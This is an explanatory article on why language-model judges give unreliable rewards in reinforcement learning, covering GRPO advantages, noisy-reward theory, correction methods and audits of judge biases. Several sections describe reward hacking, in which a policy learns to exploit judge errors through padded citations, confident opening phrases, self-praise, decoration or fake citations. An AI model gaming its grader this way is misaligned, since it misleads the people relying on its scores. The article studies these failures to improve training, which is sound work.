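# Why language-model critics give unreliable rewards in reinforcement learning, and what the remedies solve

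## How a language model's judgment becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, a grader gives the output a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the number is called the reward. For a sum or a piece of code, an ordinary program can often supply the reward by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. No such program exists for a medical explanation, a legal memo or a short story, so developers now often have a second language model, called a critic, grade the policy's outputs. (Older work on reinforcement learning uses "critic" for a network that predicts how much reward to expect.) Critics make mistakes, and the policy learns from those mistakes too.

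### Where programs fall short

A rule checker is a program that compares an answer with an answer key or runs tests on it, without using a language model. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule checkers for mathematics, using GPT-4o's labels as a proxy for the truth. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only about 86% of the correct answers. They rejected the rest mostly because of notation. In a geometry problem, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, and "3 hours" is the same as "180 minutes", but a program treats each pair as different strings unless someone has written a rule for the case.

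Open-ended questions are even harder to grade because they have no answer key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to grade chatbots on requests such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. They judged that a rule-based grading program would be extremely hard to devise, and that the older metrics that count overlap with a reference text were ineffective.

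In practice, developers mix the methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on an open model, describes using rule checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and language models for science and mathematics questions. For tasks with no checkable answer, a language model compares each response with a fixed reference response.

### Verdicts, scores and written critiques

The simplest use of a critic is to replace the rule checker. A critic that returns a verdict, a score or a preference is called a judge. In this case the judge receives the question, the policy's output and the answer key, and returns yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. It only has to recognise whether two expressions mean the same thing, rather than solve the problem itself. The key makes a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions,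 with each pair shown in both orders, it passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. They also show an elementary problem that GPT-4 misgraded even though it could solve the problem when asked separately.

On an open-ended question, the judge is usually reference-free, meaning it sees only the question and the answer. It may score the answer from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. It may instead pick the better of two answers, or mark the answer against a list of criteria. Each format has problems. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while single scores drift more than pairwise choices and can miss small differences.

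A critic can also write a critique for the policy to use as text. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model is then asked to criticise its response, and writes that getting into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to revise the response, it writes a refusal with reasons. Training then pairs the original question with the revised response, so that the model gives the better answer straight away.

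Critiques vary in how much they contain. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares a bare statement that the solution is incorrect, the same statement with the right answer attached, and a step-by-step examination of the solution. The policy uses the critique to refine its answer, and the method trains on both this verbal feedback and numerical rewards. Critiques usually won't be available once the model is in use, so *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) defines the goal as a better first attempt without feedback. A critique holds far more information than a score, and Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a spectrum of compression from full critiques down to a single number. A single number is convenient because standard training methods can use it directly.

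Over about three years from 2022, language-model judges moved from labelling data in advance to scoring each new output as the policy produced it, where the policy can adapt to the judge's tendencies. In the second stage of the 2022 method from Bai and colleagues, after the critique stage, a language model chose between pairs of responses according to written principles. Those choices helped train a separate preference model, which supplied the reward. Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied evaluation rather than training, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Earlier reward models had output only a number, but generative reward models, which followed in 2024, produced text. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained a language model to answer "Yes" or "No" and used the probability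 of "Yes" as the score. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) credits Mahan and colleagues with a similar method. One version from Zhang and colleagues writes out its checking before the verdict, which makes it a reasoning judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a judge score responses during training against a list of criteria specific to each prompt. By mid-2026 there was enough such work for a long survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen, Han and colleagues.

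### What a verdict does to the policy

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the question may have been easy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and many experiments with critics use, deals with this by comparison. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, 64 of them in the original work. The critic or checker scores every one, and the method computes an advantage for output *i*:

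$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r* is the output's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the output more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. A cap on the change in each update and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model keep the policy from moving too far. Every token of an output receives the same advantage, so a positive advantage reinforces the output's faults along with its strengths.

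Suppose a language model produces eight outputs for one prompt, two right and six wrong, and a critic correctly gives each right output a reward of 1 and each wrong output a reward of 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right output has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong output has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Now let the critic accept one of the wrong answers. The mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484, and all eight advantages move:

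| Outputs | Advantage, all verdicts correct | Advantage, one wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two right answers | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrong answer that the critic accepts | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The bad output now receives as much reinforcement as the right answers, whose own reinforcement falls by a quarter. The remaining wrong answers receive a larger penalty, although the critic's scores for them have not changed.

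The same mistake has a larger effect on a hard question. If all eight answers are wrong and the critic rejects them all, every reward is 0, no output differs from the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the critic accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, which is larger than either right answer received above, and the rest get −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If only one of the eight answers is right and the critic rejects it, every reward is again 0 and the policy doesn't learn from the right answer.

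*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on a convention. The numbers here use the population standard deviation of the eight rewards; using the sample standard deviation would shrink each advantage by about 6%. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation at all.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. In the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the output meets:

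$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *w* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c* is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. They gave "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. "Pitfall" criteria, phrased as something the answer avoids, weighed 0.9. An answer key is the special case of a single criterion, "matches the key", with weight 1.

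Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. The rubric assigns 1.0 points for naming the signs that call for urgent care (essential), 0.7 for giving a dose based on the child's weight (important) and 0.3 for suggesting fluids (optional). A response that covers the warning signs and fluids but gives no dose earns a reward of (1.0 + 0.3)/(1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.65. If the judge mistakes a passing mention of paracetamol for a dose, the reward becomes 1.00. This error shifts the advantage that GRPO computes for every output in the group.

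Other groups give negative weights to criteria that describe bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy credit for each negative criterion it avoids. The medical benchmark HealthBench instead subtracts points for each negative criterion a response triggers, so a response can score below zero. A judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall score, weighing the criteria itself; Gunjal and colleagues tried this as well.

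A rubric splits one vague judgment into several narrower ones, but a language model still makes each of them. In that work, language models also wrote the rubrics, using reference answers. The choice of judge still matters when the rubric is shared. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same rubric data with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially.

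### Errors and reward hacking

A false positive is a bad output that the critic rewards, and a false negative is a good output that it doesn't reward. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that are rewarded, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that are not. In the group of eight above, the critic rewarded one of the six bad answers, a false-positive rate of 17%, and both good ones, a false-negative rate of zero. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, which is 0.83 here. J is the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers, and it is important in the theory of noisy rewards.

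Published figures do not always follow this definition. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of a panel of three stronger models. One judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed with the panel on 61.9% of medical criteria, with 37.1% false positives and 1.0% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all marks and cannot be used directly to calculate J. They do show how lopsided a judge's errors can be, since nearly all of this one's were false positives.

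A judge's errors can be random or systematic. Systematic errors depend on a property of the question or the output, such as its format or a particular phrase. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a judge passes any output with a confident opening line, the policy can learn to write confident opening lines.

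The proxy reward is the one the policy trains on, and the true reward is the one the designer intended, or the best available measure of it. In reward hacking, the proxy rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Nobody can observe the true reward directly on open-ended tasks, so experimenters usually estimate it with a gold judge, which is a stronger model or a panel and may itself be wrong.

The two rewards can diverge even when the critic makes no error. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) used an exact verifier for a task that required citing a minimal set of features. The first version of the reward gave more weight to sufficiency and recall than to keeping the set minimal, and the policy learned to pad its citations. Within 25 training steps, the share of answers that cited an exactly minimal set dropped from 58% to 33%, and the average number of unnecessary features went from 0.5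 to 2.0, yet the reward increased slightly, by 0.012. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the same two causes in rubric training. The judge may misapply the criteria, or the criteria may leave out something that matters, and a better judge addresses only the first problem.

### A good marker can be a poor teacher

The natural way to choose a critic is to label some outputs carefully and see which candidate agrees with the labels most often. This agreement measures a real quality of the critic, but not the one training depends on.

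GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. If all eight outputs fail a criterion and the judge wrongly credits them all, a test set counts eight errors, but every reward rises by the same amount and no advantage changes. A single error on one output, as in the table above, changes every advantage. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agreement scores in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. These scores count criteria one by one and do not measure whether the weighted rewards compare competing responses correctly. On HealthBench, their 8-billion-parameter policy reached 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed better with the gold judges. They still found agreement informative, particularly for spotting very weak judges.

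Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can still train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a much less accurate one, if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write. The proof covers a simplified policy and plain gradient ascent, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but their experiments with real language models were consistent with it.

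The test set also stays fixed while the policy changes. An error that no output in the test set triggers doesn't lower the judge's test score, but triggering it may become the policy's best way to raise its reward during training. Huang and colleagues saw this with a judge they had fine-tuned to check mathematics answers. It classified answers more accurately than the model they had started from, but during training the policy learned to exploit its errors.

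## What theory predicts when the critic is wrong

The simplest theory of a faulty critic assumes that it accepts every wrong answer with one fixed probability and rejects every right answer with another, whatever the answer contains. Those two rates are then enough to predict how the policy learns. Researchers have worked out far less about errors that depend on what the policy writes.

### How random errors weaken the signal

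Let FP be the false-positive rate, FN the false-negative rate, and *r\** the true reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns FP on average and a right answer earns 1 − FN. One line covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FP} + (1 - \mathrm{FP} - \mathrm{FN})\,r^* = \mathrm{FP} + J\,r^*$$

The constant FP raises the average reward of every output by the same amount, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J. At J = 0.5, a right answer still gets a higher reward than a wrong one on average, but the gap is half as large as it should be.

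GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that random errors multiply the reward part of the expected update for a prompt by

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the rewards the critic gives. The update keeps its direction and changes in size.

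Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The rates come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule checker had 0% false positives and 10.4% false negatives, and a language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Gupta and Joshi define false positives as a share of wrong answers and false negatives as a share of right answers. If the rates follow those definitions, J is 0.896 for the rule checker and 0.502 for the judge. If the judge's rates were instead shares of all verdicts, like those from Mahmoud and colleagues in the previous section, its J would be almost zero for a policy that is right half the time.

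Taking the rates as conditional, the formula gives the fraction of the learning signal that survives on questions of different difficulty:

| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Signal left with the rule checker | Signal left with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The judge does worst on the hard question. Of 100 answers, 90 are wrong, and the judge accepts about 30 of those along with about 8 of the 10 correct ones, so most of its rewards go to wrong answers. The rule checker does worst on the easy question, where about half of the answers it gives zero reward are correct.

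### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the same quantity to predict where training ends up. They treat a prompt as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong, and follow the total probability *p* of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way, large groups and small steps, it changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

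where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the critic's rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the policy drifts with no tendency to improve, and if J is negative, it gets worse until it is always wrong. A critic only slightly better than chance would still produce a perfect policy eventually, as long as the policy sometimes gets the answer right to begin with. At J = 0.5 it would need roughly twice as many steps. Noise changes the rate of learning, in their phrase, but not its fate.

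They tested this on Python programming problems, using unit tests as the true reward and flipping rewards at random to simulate errors. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B, started at 12.8% accuracy on held-out problems. After two passes through about 10,000 training problems, it reached 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0. At J = −0.1, its accuracy fell to 0.16%. Long answers may have worsened the collapse, because the training software gave no reward to any answer that exceeded the length limit.

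At J = 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% with only false negatives and 14.6% with only false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the last stage of training, where their equations predict that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² if there are no false negatives and 1/*t* if there are some. But by that prediction, the error should have shrunk faster in the run with only false positives, which did worse.

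The early stage explains the gap better. The average difference in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is J/σ(*p*). For a question that the policy gets right 13% of the time, this is 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The order reverses once the policy is right more than half the time, so random false positives are the more harmful kind of error only on questions the policy usually gets wrong. These figures assume large groups. With eight outputs per group the difference is smaller, because a critic that rejects 70% of right answers gives no reward to any output in most groups.

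The prediction about where training ends up also leaves out GRPO's usual KL-divergence penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the reference model's. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that random errors always lower the accuracy at that point, though it stays above the reference model's.

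The size of the loss depends on the weight of the penalty. Take a question that the reference model gets right 20% of the time. With a weight of 1, the formula from El Mansouri and colleagues gives a final accuracy of 68% for a perfect critic, 60% for the MATH-500 rule checker and 41% for the judge. With a weight of 0.1, all three end above 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore can't explain a large shortfall in a real run, and a limited training budget may matter more. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) describes a direct test on small models, in which the accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation.

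### Correcting for known error rates

If random errors shrink the signal by a known factor, it should be possible to undo the damage. The backward correction, which both Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues derive, replaces each reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FP}}{J}$$

For the MATH-500 judge, the reward for an acceptance becomes 1.32 and the reward for a rejection becomes −0.67, so right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. But the two rewards are now twice as far apart, so each verdict moves the policy more and the updates are noisier. The noise grows as J approaches zero.

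In ordinary GRPO the correction has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or stretch of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues propose either using Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had.

In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean still cancels the shift. The experiments use a single pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction there multiplies every advantage by 1/J. A higher learning rate and a weaker drift penalty would together have the same effect. An improvement from the correction could mean that the original learning rate was too low and the drift penalty too strong for such a weak signal, so it is not evidence that the method identifies which verdicts were wrong.

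They tested the correction with existing reward models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. With Dr. GRPO, it improved accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, and its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2% with a reward model that rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

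The GRPO results are harder to interpret. With one reward model, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with only the shift and stretch, and 79.1% with the full correction. By El Mansouri and colleagues' argument, the shift and stretch should leave GRPO unchanged, so the 3.65-point drop looks like ordinary variation between runs. That drop is larger than the 2.65 points that the full correction gained. With the other reward model, the full correction gained 2.8 points.

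The method also requires knowing the error rates. To measure them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or adding bugs to correct code. A reward model may detect these altered answers more or less often than the mistakes a policy makes naturally, in which case the measured rates won't apply during training. Even for the altered answers, their guarantee at 95% confidence allows J to be off by about a fifth.

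Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. A simple pair of weights shows why one rate can be enough. Give each accepted answer a weight of FN and each rejected answer a weight of FN − 1. Right answers then average zero:

$$(1-\mathrm{FN})\,\mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FN}\,(\mathrm{FN}-1) = 0$$

The same sum for wrong answers comes to −J. On average, training therefore pushes the policy away from wrong answers and neither toward nor away from right ones. This is the correct direction whatever the false-positive rate, provided J is positive. According to Gupta and Joshi, the false-negative rate is estimated during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the answers that the rule checker rejected. They report that the gain with real checkers is 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule checker alone.

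Both corrections fail when the answer keys contain the policy's own mistakes. Suppose one question in five has a wrong key, and each wrong key matches half of the policy's wrong answers. On these questions the checker rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. On the other questions J is 1. If the policy is equally accurate on both groups, the overall J is 0.7, and correcting for it multiplies every advantage by 1/0.7, including those that push the policy towards wrong answers. Even exact overall error rates may not help, because nobody knows which questions need the opposite sign. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the forward correction failed on such labels even when it used the true error rates.

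A wrong key chosen at random usually does much less harm. If the key says 7,141 and the policy never writes 7,141, every output gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that a label's influence depends on whether the current policy can produce outputs that match it.

### Why averaging doesn't remove bias

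A false-positive rate of 10% can describe two different judges. One accepts any given wrong answer with 10% probability. The other always accepts a particular tenth of wrong answers and always rejects the rest. Both have the same J, but only the second has a weakness that a policy can learn to exploit.

For judges that give graded scores, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error:

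$$\text{score} = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *B* is the bias, which depends on features of the output such as its length or tone, and ε is noise. Suppose a judge scores essays out of 10, with noise of about one point either way, and gives an extra half point to essays that praise themselves. Averaging 25 independent scores for the same essay cuts the noise to about 0.2 points but leaves the half-point bonus unchanged. The bonus is then easier for an auditor to detect, but it also gives the policy a clearer training signal to produce self-praise.

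Averaging over different judges removes a bias only to the extent that the judges don't share it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Reinforcement learning already averages over many rewards, because each update combines many outputs and training runs for hundreds or thousands of updates. If the noise averages zero for every output, its effects cancel over time. The bias always acts in the same direction, so the policy in effect maximises *r*<sub>true</sub> + *B*.

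Training raises that sum without favouring the true part. At first, the policy may find it easiest to raise its score by giving better answers. Later, better answers may require knowledge the policy doesn't have, while adding a sentence of self-praise still raises the score by half a point. When Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge, reward hacking began after 68 to 478 training steps in the six runs where it occurred. The problem predates language-model judges. Gao and colleagues described it in 2022 for learned reward models and called it overoptimization.

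The random-error theory is a special case in which the bias is the same for every wrong answer and the same for every right answer. The policy can then change its average reward only by changing how often it is right, which is why J alone can decide the outcome.

### Scores that are too close together

Even a critic that ranks every output correctly can teach slowly if its scores are too close together, as the previous section noted. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of the scores by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs sampled from the policy. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

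$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If a reward model's scores are ten times closer together, the variance is 100 times smaller and this minimum time is about 4.6 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and to any policy that generates one token at a time. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training has started.

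The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates fluent text from garbled text gives a weak policy's outputs a wide range of scores, which helps the policy learn. A strong policy writes only fluent text, so the same reward model gives all its outputs similar scores. Razin and colleagues proved that, for this reason, the best reward model for one policy can train another slowly. In their experiments, a proxy reward sometimes gave better results than the true reward because it spread the outputs' scores further apart.

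Multiplying all the scores by ten would also increase the variance, and GRPO makes a similar adjustment when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Two outputs that score 0.70 and 0.71 get the same advantages as two that score 0 and 1. This helps if the small difference is real, but if the judge's scores vary by 0.05 from one reading to the next, the division mostly amplifies noise.

High variance isn't enough either. A critic that accepts or rejects each output by coin toss has the largest variance a 0/1 reward can have, but its J is zero. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that a reward model always gives the same output the same score.

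### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Training can collapse even when J starts high if the judge's errors depend on the output. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and every wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase, and rejects all others. On a hard question, the policy is right 2% of the time, and 5% of its wrong answers open with the phrase. The false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, so the theory of random errors predicts almost normal learning.

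But the judge gives the same reward to right answers and to answers with the phrase, and answers with the phrase make up 4.9% of the outputs, compared with 2% for right answers. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of answer earn equal rewards, GRPO concentrates on whichever was most common at the start, which in this example is answers with the phrase. As these answers become more common, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. The average reward approaches its maximum while accuracy approaches zero. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may change as the policy changes, but leave the analysis of that feedback to future work.

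The theoretical model also treats each prompt separately. This probably understates the danger, because an opening phrase that the critic wrongly rewards may work on thousands of questions, while a right answer usually helps with only one.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, come closer to a theory of such errors. They study plain policy gradient, which raises the probability of outputs with above-average rewards without dividing by a standard deviation. If outputs share no features, the push on an output *y* is

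$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where π(*y*) is its current probability and *r̄* is the policy's average reward. An error has a large effect only if the output is reasonably common and its reward is well above average. Misjudging a bad output therefore does little harm as long as its score stays below the average.

Some critic errors help training. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one. An accurate critic scores the mediocre answer above the average reward, and because that answer is more common, it can gain probability faster than the excellent one. Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay training for an arbitrarily long time. A critic that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this delay. Partial credit can be harmful for the same reason if partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones.

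They also proved that errors on sufficiently rare outputs barely affect training. This guarantee is weak for long runs, because the probability below which an output counts as rare shrinks exponentially with training time. A phrase that fools the judge can therefore be too rare to matter in a short run but common enough to matter in a longer one.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare errors even more influence. If all of a policy's answers to a question are wrong, and 1% of them contain a phrase the judge always accepts, the division makes the average push towards the phrase about three times as strong with groups of eight and nearly seven times as strong with groups of 64. On a question where the judge accepts half of the answers, the division only about doubles the push. Larger groups are also more likely to contain the phrase at all.

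The proofs by Shang and colleagues don't cover this, since they assume a single prompt, exact gradients and no division. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under group-relative training, and they list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as unexplored.

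## How often critics err on fixed sets of answers

The theory of noisy rewards takes a critic's error rates as given. Most published rates come from audits, in which researchers run the critic on a fixed set of answers and count its mistakes. No policy trains during an audit, so the answers don't adapt to the critic.

### How an audit works

The simplest audit needs no labels. The auditor changes only one feature that shouldn't matter, runs the judge again and counts how often the verdict changes. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and changes its choice on 20 pairs. Unless the two answers in a pair are equally good, one of the two choices must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are errors. If the judge picked the first answer both times in 18 of those 20 pairs, it has a bias towards the first position. An even split between first and second would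 look more like noise, which the auditor can check by asking the identical question twice.

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Auditors catch these consistent errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with labels from an answer key, human experts or stronger models. Many audits report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so a coin toss scores 50% and a judge with J = 0.5 scores 75%.

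### Order, length, style and self-preference

Researchers have documented biases in language-model judges since at least 2023. A bias matters most for training when the policy controls the feature that sways the judge.

The policy usually doesn't control the order in which a judge sees two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. In this benchmark, one answer in each pair is known to be better. All nine judges leaned towards the answer labelled A, even though Kohli randomised the order and the prompt warned against position bias. Their majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, so order can't have decided many of the panel's choices.

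When the training code shuffles the order, a critic's lean toward one position works like random noise. It weakens the signal, but the policy can't exploit it. Averaging the critic's results from both orders should remove most of the lean, but it requires a second call. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does this even when judging a single answer, by swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect".

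Length is a more serious problem, because the policy can always write more. The most direct test is to pad an answer without adding information and compare the scores. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) provide less direct evidence in *CARE*. They had 11 to 20 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, score the same texts, then separated the variation the judges shared into quality and other factors. On a set of peer reviews, one of the other factors had a correlation of about 0.49 with review length. On a set of safety preferences, the corresponding correlation was only 0.12. These results suggest that length affects judges' scores much more on some tasks than on others, but they don't establish that longer texts score higher, because the method can't determine the sign of such a factor.

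A policy can just as easily add decoration or fake citations. Zhao and colleagues tested judges on altered answers from G. H. Chen and colleagues (2024), who had used GPT-4 to add emojis and formatting to one version of each answer and a fake citation to another. On a scale from 1 to 10, the judges' average score changed by 0.51 points for the decoration and 0.33 for the fake citation. A majority vote over the same scores changed by 0.92 and 0.82. These figures are absolute changes, so some answers may have lost points. But half a point can be more than the difference between two decent answers to the same prompt, and GRPO rewards outputs for such differences. Some judges also accept answers with no content, such as a single colon.

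Self-preference is harder to test. If a judge usually chooses its own answers over another model's, the reason may only be that they are better, so the test needs independent labels of answer quality.

A judge can also favour answers like its own for reasons unrelated to style. Without an answer key, it often solves the question itself and compares, so it will accept a wrong answer when its own solution contains the same mistake. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites concurrent work by Lu and colleagues that found checking particularly effective when the writer and the judge come from different model families.

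Using judges from different families may not help much, though. In Kohli's tests, two judges' errors were only slightly more correlated when the judges came from the same family, by 0.05 on one task and 0.11 on RewardBench. On the first task, the three pairs with the most similar errors, such as Claude and Gemini, were all from different families.

### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

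A judge's error rates depend on whose answers it judges. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, both to answer questions and to judge answers. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. All had known answers, which the judges never saw. Each judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison uses only problems that every model had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, so both models' wrong solutions came from the same set of problems. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subject areas.

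J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's solutions to these problems. If half of the solutions were right, at most 55% of those the judge accepted would be correct.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never state a final answer, while strong models more often miss a case early on and then reason coherently from there. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the mistakes at scale, so their explanation also relies on a language-model judge.

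False negatives depend more on the question. GPT-4o rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, according to figures Gupta and Joshi cite from this work. This is partly because the judge tends to solve the problem itself. On hard problems its solution is often wrong, and it then rejects a right answer that doesn't match. Zhou and colleagues found this mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems.

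On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a judge worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer. When the policy is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option half the time, so the judge accepts half of the wrong answers. This gives

$$J = 1 - 0.5 - 1 = -0.5$$

and training on such questions would push the policy away from the right answer. With ten options, the same judge would accept only one wrong answer in nine, and J would be about −0.11. Zhou and colleagues did observe balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning questions, some of which have only three options. They didn't observe it in mathematics, where answers are open-ended and two wrong answers seldom match.

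Using a more capable judge only partly solves the problem. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy near 70% as judges. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning judges, which rejected more wrong answers on easier problems, but they too missed more mistakes in answers written by stronger models.

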